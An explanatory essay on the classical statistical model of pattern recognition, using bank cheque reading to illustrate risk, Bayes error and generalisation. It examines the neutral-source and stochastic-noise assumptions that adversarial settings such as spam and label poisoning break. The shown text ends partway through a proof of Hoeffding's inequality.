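# The classical statistical model of pattern recognition and its two implicit assumptions

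## The classical model, from data source to decision

In pattern recognition, a machine sorts objects into classes using measurements of them. It may read a handwritten digit, decide whether a smear test contains abnormal cells, identify a person from a photograph of an iris, or decide whether a credit card transaction is fraudulent. For most such problems, nobody knows how to write down a rule that works, but people can collect examples whose class they already know and have a computer program derive a rule from them. The machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) treats this activity, now called supervised learning, as the same subject that engineers of the 1960s called pattern recognition.

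The classical statistical model is the standard mathematical account of when and why a rule derived from old examples also works on new objects. It combines a chain of processing stages, from the world to a decision, with a probability distribution that represents all uncertainty about what enters the chain. In *Wild Patterns*, a lecture on the security of machine learning, Biggio draws the chain as a data source, a measurement, a feature vector, a learning algorithm and a classifier, and adds a single disturbance, labelled "stochastic noise".

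Reading bank cheques illustrates the chain well, because it was among the earliest applications and engineers have described it in detail. A customer writes an amount in figures, and a machine at the bank has to return the same amount. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes one such machine, which several banks in the United States had used since June 1996. It read millions of cheques per day according to one part of the paper, and millions per month according to another.

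### From the pen to a list of numbers

The chain begins with the data source, the term for whatever produces the objects. Here the source is the bank's customers, and the objects are the slips of paper they write on. The machine has to recover which digit the customer meant at each place, and this intended digit is the label, written $y$. The source involves chance, since nobody knows which digit the next customer will write or whether she crosses her sevens. Some digits also turn up more often than others, and the frequency of a class, before anyone has looked at the object, is called its prior probability.

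During acquisition, a scanner turns the cheque into a grid of numbers, one grey level for each small square of the surface. Dust, uneven light, movement under the lens and static in the electronics all change these numbers slightly, so two scans of the same cheque differ. Such errors are the noise in Biggio's diagram.

The scanner delivers a whole cheque, but the recogniser handles one character at a time, so a segmentation stage has to find the amount and cut it into digits. LeCun and colleagues count this among the hardest problems in handwriting recognition. The right half of a 4 cut down the middle looks like a 1, and the right half of an 8 looks like a 3. The usual remedy is to make many more cuts than necessary, score every candidate piece with the recogniser, and keep the combination of pieces with the best total score. Another module then rejects readings that are not grammatical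 as amounts of money. Chance enters here through the handwriting again, since two digits may touch, and through the cutting procedure, which sometimes cuts in the wrong place.

Feature extraction turns the image of one character into a short list of numbers, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, called the feature vector. Designers have a lot of freedom in choosing these numbers. *Statistical Pattern Recognition*, a January 2000 review by Jain, Duin and Mao, uses a collection of 2,000 handwritten numerals from Dutch utility maps, each a black-and-white image of 30 by 48 pixels. It lists six ways to describe the same images, including 240 averages over small windows of pixels, 76 coefficients that describe the shape of the outline, and just 6 "morphological" features. Each numeral becomes a point in a space of $d$ dimensions, and designers hope that the 3s land in one region and the 7s in another.

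Feature extraction adds no randomness, since the same image always gives the same numbers, but it does lose information. Reducing 1,440 pixels to 6 numbers sends many different images to the same point, and if some of those images are 3s and others are 7s, no later stage can tell them apart. This is why, as LeCun and colleagues report, the feature extractor traditionally took up most of the design effort, and designers had to start again with each new problem.

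### From examples to a classifier

A classifier, written $h$, is a rule that assigns a class to every possible feature vector. A learning algorithm takes a training set and produces one classifier. The training set is a list of $n$ examples $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$, where $x_i$ is a feature vector and $y_i$ is the correct label, which a person has supplied.

The perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt devised in 1957, is one of the simplest learning algorithms. Rosenblatt's machine had 400 light sensors in a 20 by 20 grid and sorted images into two classes. It multiplied each sensor reading by a weight, added up the results, and chose one class if the sum was positive and the other if it was not. During training, it changed the weights only when it misclassified an image, shifting them towards the right answer for that image. The weights at the end of training are the classifier.

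Other algorithms look for other kinds of boundary between the classes, and the choice matters a lot. Kuncheva and Whitaker, in *Pattern recognition and classification*, trained seven kinds of classifier on one artificial problem with two features and two classes. A classifier with a straight-line boundary got 38.7% of the test points wrong. The error rate was 19.2% for copying the label of the nearest training point and 14.8% for a small neural network. They add that no kind of classifier is best for all problems, so this ranking is little guide to how the classifiers would rank on another problem.

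Chance affects the learning stage because the training set is a random sample. A different batch of cheques would have given a different training set and hence a somewhat different classifier. Some labels may also be wrong, because the clerk who typed them misread a digit or hit the wrong key. Once training is over, though, the classifier is usually a fixed function, and the only uncertainty is about which inputs it will receive.

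In the bank, the classifier also needs to be able to reject a cheque, because a misread amount is expensive, whereas a rejected cheque takes a clerk a few seconds to handle. LeCun and colleagues therefore compute a confidence for each reading and reject the cheque if the confidence is below a threshold. On 646 business cheques, the system read 82% correctly, misread 1% and rejected 17%. Its predecessor had rejected 31% at the same error rate. These cheques were machine-printed, so the figures don't measure how well the system read handwriting.

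### Risk and empirical risk

The model describes all the randomness that arises before the classifier, from variation in customers' handwriting to dust on the scanner glass, with a single probability distribution $D$ over pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ is the feature vector and $y$ is the true class. One draw from $D$ represents a customer writing a digit and the bank scanning, cutting out and measuring it. Nobody at the bank knows $D$, but the model only requires that it exists.

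It also requires that the examples be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that no draw affects another and all come from the same $D$. In Hardt and Recht's example, picking one eligible American voter uniformly at random, over and over, gives an i.i.d. sample of the electorate. Real samples fall short because some voters can't be reached and others refuse to answer. On a cheque, one person writes all the digits of the amount, so independence is more plausible between cheques than within one. Hardt and Recht acknowledge that they set such difficulties aside in their treatment of learning, as is common in the theory.

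Given $D$, the quality of a classifier is a single number. The risk of $h$ is its probability of error on a fresh draw:

$$R(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,h(x) \neq y\,]$$

(If some mistakes cost more than others, each mistake counts with its cost, and the risk is the expected cost.) Because $D$ is unknown, nobody can calculate the risk directly. What anyone can calculate is the empirical risk, the share of errors on a given sample $S$ of $n$ examples:

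$$R_S(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\,h(x_i) \neq y_i\,]$$

where the symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Many learning algorithms amount to a search, within some family of classifiers, for one with low empirical risk on the training set, a strategy known as empirical risk minimisation. Hardt and Recht point to an identity that looks trivial and organises the whole theory: the risk equals the empirical risk plus the difference between the two. The learning algorithm can push down the empirical risk by computation. The difference, which they call the generalisation gap, is a matter of probability, and bounds on it rest on the i.i.d. assumption.

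The error on the training set can be much lower than the error on new data. Take a classifier that stores every training image with its label and answers "0" to any image it has not stored. Its empirical risk is zero, as long as no two identical images carry different labels, but it is useless on new cheques. Engineers therefore measure the error on a test set, a separate sample from the same source that is not used in training. When data are scarce, they often use cross-validation instead. They split the data into, say, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once.

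Even a properly conducted test gives only an estimate. One per cent of 646 cheques is six or seven cheques, and random sampling alone gives the one per cent figure a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points.

### The best possible classifier

Suppose that someone did know $D$. What would the ideal classifier be? For a given feature vector $x$, each class has a posterior probability $P(y \mid x)$, the probability that the object belongs to that class given what the measurements show. Bayes' theorem gets it from two other quantities: it is proportional to the prior probability of the class multiplied by the density of $x$ within that class. If 70% of all images with a particular feature vector are 7s and 30% are 1s, then answering "7" is wrong 30% of the time, and answering "1" is wrong 70% of the time. So the best answer is the class with the largest posterior probability. Since this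 holds at each $x$ separately, a classifier that always gives that answer has the lowest risk of any classifier whatsoever. This is the Bayes rule, and its risk is the Bayes error:

$$R^* = \mathbb{E}\left[\,1 - \max_y P(y \mid x)\,\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all feature vectors that the source produces.

The Bayes error is usually above zero, and more data or computing power won't lower it. Hardt and Recht show this with simplified data on a population of abalone, a type of sea snail, whose sex a classifier has to predict from the number of rings on the shell. Even with the entire population counted, the best rule is to predict the majority sex at each number of rings, which is male up to eight rings and female from nine. That rule still makes many mistakes because the two sexes have nearly the same distribution of rings.

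Changing the measurements can lower the Bayes error. A sharper scanner or an additional feature replaces $D$ with another distribution, in which the classes may overlap less. The Bayes error therefore depends on both the source and the measuring apparatus.

### A worked example with two classes

Suppose the machine has to tell only 1s from 7s, both are equally common, and the designer has chosen a single feature, the length of the top stroke. On a suitable scale, this length is normally distributed with a mean of 0 for the 1s and 2 for the 7s, and a standard deviation of 1 for both.

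With equal priors, the Bayes rule picks whichever class has the higher density at $x$. The logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is

$$\log\frac{p(x \mid 7)}{p(x \mid 1)} = -\tfrac{1}{2}(x-2)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 = 2x - 2$$

which is positive exactly when $x$ is above 1. So the best classifier is a threshold halfway between the means. It gets a 1 wrong when the stroke comes out more than one standard deviation longer than average, and that happens with probability 15.9%. By symmetry the same goes for the 7s. The Bayes error is 15.9%, and no classifier that uses this feature alone can beat it.

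Suppose the scanner also adds an error to each reading, normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1 and independent of everything else. Variances of independent quantities add, so the feature now has variance 2 within each class, or a standard deviation of about 1.41. The best threshold is still 1, but it is now only 0.71 standard deviations from either mean, so the error rate rises to 24.0%.

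The designer can calculate that 24.0% error before the machine reads any cheques. The noise follows a fixed law that does not depend on where the threshold lies. It moves some 7s below the threshold and moves others that would have fallen below it back above. The risk depends only on the average effect, which is known. Averaging repeated scans also reduces this kind of noise. With four scans per cheque, the variance of the noise drops to a quarter and the error falls to 18.6%. With enough scans, the error gets as close to 15.9% as the bank wants.

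In the same example, the machine can make fewer errors if it is allowed to reject cheques. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and a rejected cheque costs 0.1. The expected cost of answering equals the probability of being wrong, so the machine should answer only if the larger posterior probability is at least 90%. Without scanner noise, this means rejecting everything between about −0.1 and 2.1. Errors fall from 15.9% to 1.8% of all digits, but the machine rejects 52% of all digits. The rejection rate is this high because the feature is weak, so a bank would do better to look for more features.

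More features bring a difficulty of their own once the classifier has to come from examples. Jain and colleagues reproduce a calculation by Trunk that starts from exactly this problem (with the means at −1 and 1, which changes nothing) and then adds features, each independent of the others and each a little less informative than the one before. If the means are known, every new feature helps, and the error tends to zero. If the learning algorithm has to estimate the means from $n$ labelled examples, every new feature also brings a new estimation error. Trunk's formulas give the following for $n = 10$:

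| Number of features | Error, means known | Error, means estimated from 10 examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15.9% | 18.1% |
| 10 | 4.4% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 1.1% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 23.6% |

In the right-hand column, the error eventually climbs towards 50%, no better than tossing a coin. The Bayes error only falls as features are added, but the risk of the classifier a designer can build falls and then rises. Jain and colleagues report a rule of thumb used at the time, at least ten training examples per class for each feature, and note that more complex classifiers need a higher ratio.

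### Where the model came from

The decision theory is older than the machines. Hardt and Recht trace it to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in 1939 treated classification as minimising expected loss under a known probability law. Radar engineers used his ideas during the Second World War to decide whether a noisy echo was an aircraft. Chow (1957), an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, applied the approach to reading characters. His optimum system is a larger version of the worked example above. It has one channel for each character, which computes how probable the observed signal is if that character was on the paper, another channel for rejection, and a network that compares them. The design depends on prior knowledge of the signals and the noise, and one of Chow's examples covers additive Gaussian noise.

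Chow's method requires the designer to know the distributions. Over the next few years, researchers began to work from samples instead. Highleyman (1961) applied the decision-theoretic model to hand-printed numbers, and Highleyman (1962), in *Linear Decision Functions, with Application to Pattern Recognition*, divided a recognition machine into a "receptor", which makes the measurements, and a "categorizer", which decides on the class. Hardt and Recht credit Highleyman with proposing to replace the risk with its average over a sample, a step they regard as the origin of machine learning as it exists today. Chow (1962) simulated a recogniser on a computer, first estimating its parameters from sample characters and then using the estimates to recognise characters. He had 50 sets of hand-printed letters and digits, which he called a rather small sample.

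In *A pattern identification system using linear decision functions*, Griffin, King and Tunis describe an experimental reader, trained by a variant of Rosenblatt's method, for the magnetic-ink characters that banks used. According to Biggio, the popular applications of the sixties were sorting bank cheques, recognising aerial photographs and detecting particle tracks in bubble chambers.

The field had settled into a standard form by the mid-1970s. According to a 1974 survey, more than 500 papers and about half a dozen books had already been published. One of the books was *Pattern Classification and Scene Analysis* (1973) by Richard Duda and Peter Hart. Nearly fifty years later, Hardt and Recht found it close enough to current practice to model their own opening chapters on it. In 2000, Jain and colleagues counted roughly 350 papers on pattern recognition in the field's main journal since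 1979, about 300 of which followed the statistical approach.

### What deep learning changed

The largest change to the chain since then is in how the features are obtained. LeCun and colleagues argued that the learning algorithm should find the features instead of designers crafting them by hand. Their cheque reader used a convolutional neural network, a classifier of many layers in which the early layers apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. The network takes pixels as input, and training adjusts the weights in all the layers together, so the early layers come to extract features and the last ones to classify them. Deep learning, the training of networks with many such layers on large data sets, made this the normal way to build image and speech recognisers.

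LeCun and colleagues wanted to train the entire chain, including segmentation, to minimise errors on whole cheques. In the commercial system this had little effect because the joint training adjusted only a small subset of the parameters. They attributed the improvement mainly to a bigger network with more data, better use of the grammar of amounts, and a design that was easier to tune.

Merging the two stages changes the model only modestly. The vector $x$ becomes the grid of pixels, $D$ becomes a distribution over labelled grids, and $h$ becomes a much more complicated function. The definitions of risk and empirical risk stay the same, as does the separation of training set and test set. Hardt and Recht, writing when deep learning was already dominant, consider the practice of machine learning "surprisingly similar to pattern classification of the 1960s". They describe the common premise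 as a fixed process that generates both the training examples and the later test cases.

Biggio identifies two assumptions in that premise that the diagram of the chain leaves implicit. The first is that the data source does not depend on the classifier. The second is that the noise affecting the data is stochastic, meaning it arises at random and independently of the classifier.

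## What the two assumptions say and why they seemed safe

In November 2018, Biggio gave a lecture at a winter school in Trieste, based on a tutorial he had prepared with Fabio Roli, a colleague at the University of Cagliari. He printed the two assumptions next to his diagram of the chain, then reversed both for spam filtering, where the source is "not neutral" and the noise is adversarial because spammers craft it to cause errors. Biggio (2021), in *Machine Learning Security*, repeated the wording almost unchanged for students at Cagliari. The University of Cagliari's *Machine Learning Security* (2025), with Biggio as instructor, started again in October 2025, and SESAR Lab held a seminar that November, *Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2025), on how models perform when adversaries try to exploit their weaknesses.

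Both assumptions need sharpening before anyone can use them in a proof. Write $D(h)$ for the distribution of feature vectors and classes that the source produces while classifier $h$ is in use. The source is neutral if

$$D(h) = D(h') \quad \text{for all classifiers } h \text{ and } h'$$

so that replacing one classifier with another leaves the incoming objects as they were. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, characterises ordinary supervised learning by the same equation, and then studies what happens without it.

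Let $z = (x, y)$ be the correct feature vector and class of an object, and let $\tilde z$ be what a machine or clerk records. The noise is stochastic if $\tilde z$ follows a probability law $q(\tilde z \mid z)$ that stays the same regardless of the classifier and the other examples, as with dust on a scanner. The noise is adversarial if someone picks $\tilde z$ from a limited set of permitted alterations of $z$ to make the learner or the classifier fail. For example, there may be a maximum number of words that a spammer can change in a message.

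As Biggio points out, communication engineers already had this distinction. In Claude Shannon's model of a noisy channel, errors occur at random, and the channel is unlikely to make far more of them than usual. In Richard Hamming's model, the channel can corrupt a message in any way, up to a fixed number of errors. Suppose a sender transmits 20 bits, each of them five times, and the receiver takes a majority vote over each group of five. If every transmitted symbol flips with probability 10%, a vote goes wrong only when at least three of its five symbols flip, which has a probability of 0.9%. On average, the receiver gets 0.17 of the 20 bits wrong. An opponent who can flip 10 of the 100 symbols will put three flips into each of three groups, and the receiver will get 3 bits wrong every time. The number of flips is about the same in both cases, but the opponent does more damage because she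 knows how the receiver decodes.

### What makes the assumptions implicit

Learning theorists list their assumptions. For example, *Statistical Learning Theory*, an introduction to the field by von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), makes five points about the distribution behind the data: it may be any distribution, the labels may be partly random, the examples are drawn independently, the distribution does not change over time, and the learner does not know it. The list does not include the assumption that the distribution stays the same when the classifier changes. The closest point is that the distribution does not change over time, but that is a different claim.

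*Ensuring Learning Guarantees on Concept Drift Detection with Statistical Learning Theory* (2020), a paper on data streams whose distribution shifts, gives largely the same list. It identifies independence and the fixed distribution as the assumptions hardest to maintain in practice. The list again omits the classifier's own effect on the data.

The notation makes the omission easy to overlook. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), following a standard textbook, describes a framework that starts from "some true but unknown distribution" $D$ and is "fully agnostic" about its shape. A typical theorem begins with "for any distribution $D$" and introduces the classifiers afterwards, so $D$ can have any shape but must be the same for every classifier being compared. The freedom over shape makes the assumption look as weak as possible. In the definition of risk, $\Pr_{(x,y)\sim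 D}[h(x) \neq y]$, the classifier $h$ appears only inside the brackets. If the source responds to the classifier, the bank's actual error rate is $\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D(h)}[h(x) \neq y]$. A reader who has seen only the version with plain $D$ has no reason to ask whether the distribution depends on $h$.

The assumption about noise is similarly hard to see. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf allow for wrong labels, such as the occasional mistakes people make when sorting emails into spam and not spam by hand. They include both these mistakes and overlap between the classes in the conditional probability of a label given the features, $P(y \mid x)$, since for learning it makes no difference which of the two makes the labels uncertain. This treatment only works for errors that have a fixed probability. Spam is a slightly odd example, because the people who send it want the filter to fail.

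### Four separate claims

People who say that "the data are i.i.d." often mean several things at once. Four claims are worth separating:

- Independence: no example affects any other.
- Shared distribution: the training examples and the later cases come from the same $D$.
- Stability: $D$ does not change over time.
- Neutrality: $D$ does not depend on $h$.

Any one of these can fail while the other three hold, and the consequences differ.

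Suppose the bank picks 100 customers at random and collects 100 digits from each. Each digit on its own is a fair draw from the population of digits, but digits by the same person resemble each other, so they aren't independent. If the classifier's errors on two digits by one writer have a correlation of 0.1, the 10,000 digits give an estimate of the error rate only about as precise as 917 independent digits would. The estimate is still unbiased, but the bank would overestimate its precision if it assumed the digits were independent.

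Suppose the bank collects its training digits from many of its own clerks, one digit each, and then reads customers' cheques. The examples are independent, clerks and customers write as they always have, and nobody reacts to the classifier. Only the assumption of a shared distribution fails. Drug discovery, which von Luxburg and Schölkopf give as an example of a failure of independence, arguably belongs at least partly here. Chemists test few compounds because tests are expensive, and they choose those few carefully. This makes the tested compounds unrepresentative, and would do so even if each were chosen independently of the others.

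This kind of failure can be fairly harmless. The statistician Glenn Shafer (Shafer (2009), in *Comments on Harman and Kulkarni's "Reliable Reasoning"*) argues that many methods still predict well when the distribution of $x$ varies, as long as the relation between $x$ and $y$ is reasonably stable. It is enough, for instance, that $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same and that each label, given its features, does not depend on earlier examples. If the clerks' sevens and the customers' sevens look alike and the clerks just write fewer of them, training on clerks costs little. (The argument gives no help with a shape that clerks never write at all.)

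Seasonal change breaks only the stability assumption. A classifier that diagnoses influenza from symptoms might miss 20% of the patients who have it and raise a false alarm for 5% of those who don't. If 30% of patients have influenza in the winter half of the year and 2% in the summer half, the error rate is 9.5% in winter and 5.3% in summer. A training sample from random dates across the year has the same distribution as a full year of use, and it correctly gives the yearly average of 7.4%, but a doctor who relies on that figure in January will underestimate the error rate. The source is still neutral, because influenza is more common in winter whichever classifier the doctor uses.

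Change over time is also the oldest objection to learning from frequencies. Shafer recounts that in 1703 Jacob Bernoulli explained his law of large numbers to Leibniz with an example about mortality. If the younger person of a pair outlived the older in 1,000 cases and died first in 500, Bernoulli said, then the younger is twice as likely to outlive the older as to die first. Leibniz objected that "new diseases attack mankind", so no number of past deaths limits what can happen next.

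Neutrality can fail even when the population would otherwise stay the same. Suppose a lender has for years approved loans on the basis of time in employment. Half of the applicants have a savings account, and 90% of them repay, compared with 20% of the others. The rule "predict repayment if there is a savings account" would therefore be wrong for only 15% of past applicants (10% of those with an account and 20% of those without). The past data are independent, stable and representative of the applicants who will arrive next month under the present rule. Then the lender adopts the new rule, applicants learn of it, and everybody opens an account, which is free and makes nobody more likely to repay. The rule now predicts repayment for all applicants, but only 55% of them repay, so it is wrong 45% of the time.

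More data would not have helped the analyst. Every applicant in the file applied under the old rule, so a million of them would still have given 15%, and a test for drift would have found none. Neutrality is a claim about what would happen under classifiers that nobody has used yet, and an analyst can't test it with data gathered under a single classifier without a further assumption about how the source behaves.

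The security literature tends to blur this distinction. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) traces the trouble with classical testing to a "stationarity assumption", that data in operation follow the same distribution as the design data, and describes problems with an adaptive adversary as highly non-stationary. That fits an arms race in which each side keeps adapting, but the lender's applicants were stationary until the lender acted. A footnote in the paper does separate ordinary drift from adversarial change on practical grounds. Under ordinary drift, a system is judged by whether it recovers quickly after a change. With an adversary, the designer wants to work out the likely attacks before deployment, which makes sense only if the change depends on what the designer deploys.

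### Combining the two assumptions

Neutrality and random noise can each hold or fail, which gives four combinations.

| | Random noise | Deliberate noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Neutral source** | Bank cheques: customers write as they always do, and the scanner adds dust and static | Vandalised labels: someone falsifies training labels without ever seeing the classifier |
| **Responsive source** | Loan applicants: they adapt to the scoring rule, and clerks make occasional typing errors | Spam: senders write for the filter and disguise the words it looks for |

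The vandal needs some explanation, since it may seem that anyone who wants a classifier to fail must be responding to it. Suppose the bank has 10,000 labelled digits, of which 300 are sevens with a crossbar, and a disgruntled clerk can change 200 labels. If 200 random typing errors hit the collection, about six of the crossed sevens get a wrong label, and almost any learning algorithm copes. The disgruntled clerk instead marks 200 of the crossed sevens as ones. A learner that goes with the majority will then read every crossed seven as a one. The clerk hasn't seen the classifier, which doesn't exist yet, and the bank's customers go on writing exactly as before. So the source is neutral and the noise is deliberate. (Whether deliberate noise is really a separate problem, or just one more way for the training data to come from the wrong source, depends on where the proof of the generalisation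 guarantee uses each assumption.)

A loan applicant who opens a savings account only to satisfy the rule is acting much like a spammer who adds innocent words to a message. The difference is that the applicant really does have the account. The lender measured it correctly, apart from the occasional typing error, but it is no longer informative.

De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, give an example of a responsive source in which nobody is trying to manipulate the score. A prosecutor's office uses a score to decide which cases to work on first. The staff then interview more witnesses and analyse more evidence in the priority cases. This changes which cases are viable, which is what the score was meant to assess. The classifier's users therefore change the data themselves, even though they want the classifier to be right.

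Spam breaks both assumptions, and Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues had already modelled it as a game between classifier and adversary in 2004. Biggio concludes that adversarial tasks are a "mission impossible" for the classical model. This is fair as a statement about guarantees, because the proof that a classifier will do well no longer holds when an assumption fails. A particular classifier may still do well for other reasons.

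### Why nature seemed a safe source

Biggio describes cheque sorting and the analysis of aerial photographs and particle tracks in the 1960s as specialised applications for professional users. A source can respond to a classifier only if someone at the source learns something about the classifier's decisions, can change the objects, and has a reason to change them. In these applications at least one of those conditions was usually missing.

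Particle tracks are the clearest case. By the time a program analyses the photograph, the particle has already passed through the chamber, so the program's output cannot change the track. The noise comes from bubbles, optics and film. Physicists might take different photographs next time because of the program's results, but for a given experimental set-up, physics determines the distribution of tracks.

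The people who write cheques mostly want what the bank wants. A customer who writes "70" hopes that the machine will read "70", and even a forger who has altered the amount wants the machine to read the altered figure correctly. If customers did adapt to the machine, they would probably write more clearly, and the error rate would fall. Banks went further in that direction with the magnetic-ink characters that Griffin and colleagues' machine read, which are printed specifically for machines to read. The theory's guarantee doesn't cover a source that depends on the classifier, even when the dependence is helpful, but banks would have had no reason to object to dependence that reduced errors.

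Aerial photographs fit the standard model less well because, along with fields and coastlines, they can include things that people have deliberately hidden, such as a vehicle parked under a net. Radar, which gave rise to some of the early decision theory, presented the same difficulty, because the crew of an enemy aircraft has good reason to confuse the echo. Pattern recognition and closely related work therefore involved opponents from the start. The standard model nevertheless treated every disturbance of a signal as chance, and this worked for the cases that most researchers studied.

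### A form of the uniformity that induction needs

Philosophers have long asked what entitles anyone to expect that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones. The traditional answer, that nature is uniform, is hard to justify without already relying on past experience. This is David Hume's problem of induction. The philosopher Gilbert Harman and the engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni connected it with learning theory in their book *Reliable Reasoning* (2007). Their *Precis* of the book presents statistical learning theory as a way to assess how reliable inductive methods are, meaning how likely their conclusions are to be correct. This assessment requires assuming that an unknown "background" probability distribution produces both the data and the new cases.

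That assumption takes over the role of the uniformity of nature. It is weaker than the traditional principle in one respect, because the distribution can have any shape and the labels can be partly random, but the process that generates the cases must be uniform. A review of *Reliable Reasoning* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains the set-up with letter recognition. People's attempts at writing letters arrive at random according to the distribution, and a teacher "truthfully" specifies the intended letter, which rules out false labels from the vandal.

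Sampling from a fixed distribution doesn't justify induction by itself, however. Duin and Pękalska, in *The Science of Pattern Recognition*, call the assumption of a fixed and stationary distribution "very strong", but they also argue that learning is impossible without some background knowledge about the problem. One of their reasons is Watanabe's Ugly Duckling Theorem. Suppose characters differ only in whether they have a crossbar and whether they have a loop. There are then four possible kinds of character. Every logical combination of the two properties picks out a subset of the four kinds, so there are 16 distinct statements, and exactly four of them are true of both kinds in any pair. Counted this way, all pairs are equally similar, and a learner can't infer anything about one kind from examples of another.

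To get further, a learner has to treat some similarities as more important than others. Duin and Pękalska think the most promising basis for doing so is an old principle called the compactness hypothesis. It requires that a small variation in an object change its representation only slightly, and it comes with the expectation that a sufficiently small variation won't change the object's class. For example, a seven with a slightly longer stroke is still a seven, and its representation is close to those of other sevens. This uniformity among similar objects is different from the uniformity from one draw to the next that the i.i.d. assumption describes, and classifiers that work in practice rely on both.

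Neutrality adds a condition that the traditional problem of induction mostly left out, that the learner's conclusion doesn't affect the thing being predicted. Someone who has seen a thousand white swans and concludes that the next one will be white doesn't change its colour by doing so. For natural objects, this independence is so obvious that nobody needs to state it. If the source responds to the learner, induction requires the future to resemble the past whichever conclusion the learner reaches and acts on. The lender's savings-account rule shows how this can fail despite a flawless past record.

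Shafer is sceptical of the whole i.i.d. picture because he doubts that probabilities stay fixed in many applications. He notes that the standard data sets in machine learning generally fail tests of exchangeability, the slightly weaker condition that reordering the examples leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Researchers therefore habitually shuffle the data before applying methods that assume it. Shafer also recalls that in 1960 the statistician Jerzy Neyman declared that science had moved on from static populations to processes in which chance evolves. Pattern recognition was adopting the static picture at about the same time. Shafer's doubts concern stability more than neutrality, though, and a model in which probabilities evolve by themselves leaves out the classifier just as the i.i.d. model does.

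### Predictions that change what they predict

Social scientists worried about neutrality, under other names, well before machines could classify anything. Perdomo has collected this history. In his 1928 thesis, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because a public forecast can defeat itself. If a government bureau announces a shortage of wheat next year, farmers plant more wheat, and the shortage doesn't come. In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton wrote about predictions that come true because people believe them, which he named "self-fulfilling prophecies". For example, a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail can ruin the bank, because depositors rush to withdraw their money.

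Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed point theorems in 1954 to show that a public prediction can be correct even if it affects the outcome. Suppose a candidate's supporters stay at home when victory looks safe, so that a published forecast of $p$ leads to an actual vote share of $g(p) = 0.8 - 0.4p$. A pollster who publishes 60% will see 56%, and one who publishes 56% will see 57.6%. But a forecast of 57.1% will be correct, since $p = 0.8 - 0.4p$ gives $p = 4/7$. A correct forecast exists whenever $g$ is continuous and both the forecast and the result lie between 0 and 1. The difference $g(p) - p$ can't be negative at $p = 0$ or positive at $p = 1$, so it must be zero somewhere in that range.

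Two gaps remained. The proofs established that a correct forecast exists but gave no efficient way of finding it, and they relied on continuity. If all drivers avoid a road when the published probability of a traffic jam is 50% or more, and all take it otherwise, then no single forecast is right. Perdomo closes both gaps with methods from learning theory. A forecaster can always learn predictions that agree with the outcomes on average, however abruptly people react, provided that she may randomise. On the road, she could choose between 49% and 50% at random in almost equal proportions. The road would then be jammed on about half of the days, as the forecasts suggest. (Anyone who looked at the 50% days separately would find that there was never a jam on them, so the agreement is only as good as the checks one applies.)

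Perdomo also shows that such agreement may be of little use. Suppose an event happens with exactly the probability the forecaster announces, so that every announcement is correct. Announcing 50% makes the event as unpredictable as possible, while announcing 100% makes it certain. Both forecasts are correct, but only the second lets anyone know what will happen. Researchers in the 1950s asked whether a prediction could remain correct after it was published. For a source that reacts, we must also ask which of several such predictions to prefer, a question that never arises for a neutral source.

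Most of this debate concerned a single public number, such as a price or a share of the vote. The philosopher Ian Hacking later made a related point about classification. People who learn how others classify them may change their behaviour, so that the class no longer has the features by which experts first recognised it. He called this looping and contrasted it with the classification of things such as quarks, which are unaware of how they are classified.

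There is disagreement about how much of current practice falls on the human side of that contrast. De Unánue and Sobrino call the influence of models on their own data the fundamental condition of "all applied ML". That is too broad if it includes bubble chambers, but their paper covers only institutions such as governments, courts and health services, and exempts scientific work on stationary data. The claim is much more plausible within those institutions, since an office that scores people or cases usually does so to treat them differently.

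## How the generalisation guarantee is proved

A generalisation guarantee is a theorem that the gap between a classifier's empirical risk and its risk stays below a given size for all but a small share of possible training samples, say 5%. The standard proof covers a single classifier first, then a finite list of candidates, and finally infinite families.

Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, sets up the problem with three components. A generator produces feature vectors independently from one distribution, a supervisor labels each vector according to a second distribution, and a learning machine chooses one classifier from a given set. Vapnik describes both distributions as "fixed but unknown". In the bank, the customers and the scanner are the generator, and the clerk who types in the labels is the supervisor. The learning machine receives information from the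 generator and the supervisor but sends none back.

### A single classifier, fixed in advance

Suppose the bank buys a finished digit reader from a company that has never seen the bank's cheques, and tries it on 10,000 labelled digits. Let $\xi_i$ be 1 if the reader gets digit $i$ wrong and 0 otherwise. The empirical risk is the average of the $\xi_i$, and each $\xi_i$ has expected value $R(h)$. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far such an average is likely to stray from its expected value:

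$$\Pr\big[\,|R_S(h)-R(h)|\ge\varepsilon\,\big]\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

The proof fits on one line. For any $s>0$,

$$\Pr[R_S(h)-R(h)\ge\varepsilon]\;\le\; e^{-sn\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{i} e^{s(\xi_i-R(h))}\Big]\;=\;e^{-sn\varepsilon}\prod_{i}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{s(\xi_i-R(h))}\big]\;\le\; e^{-sn\varepsilon+ns^2/8}$$

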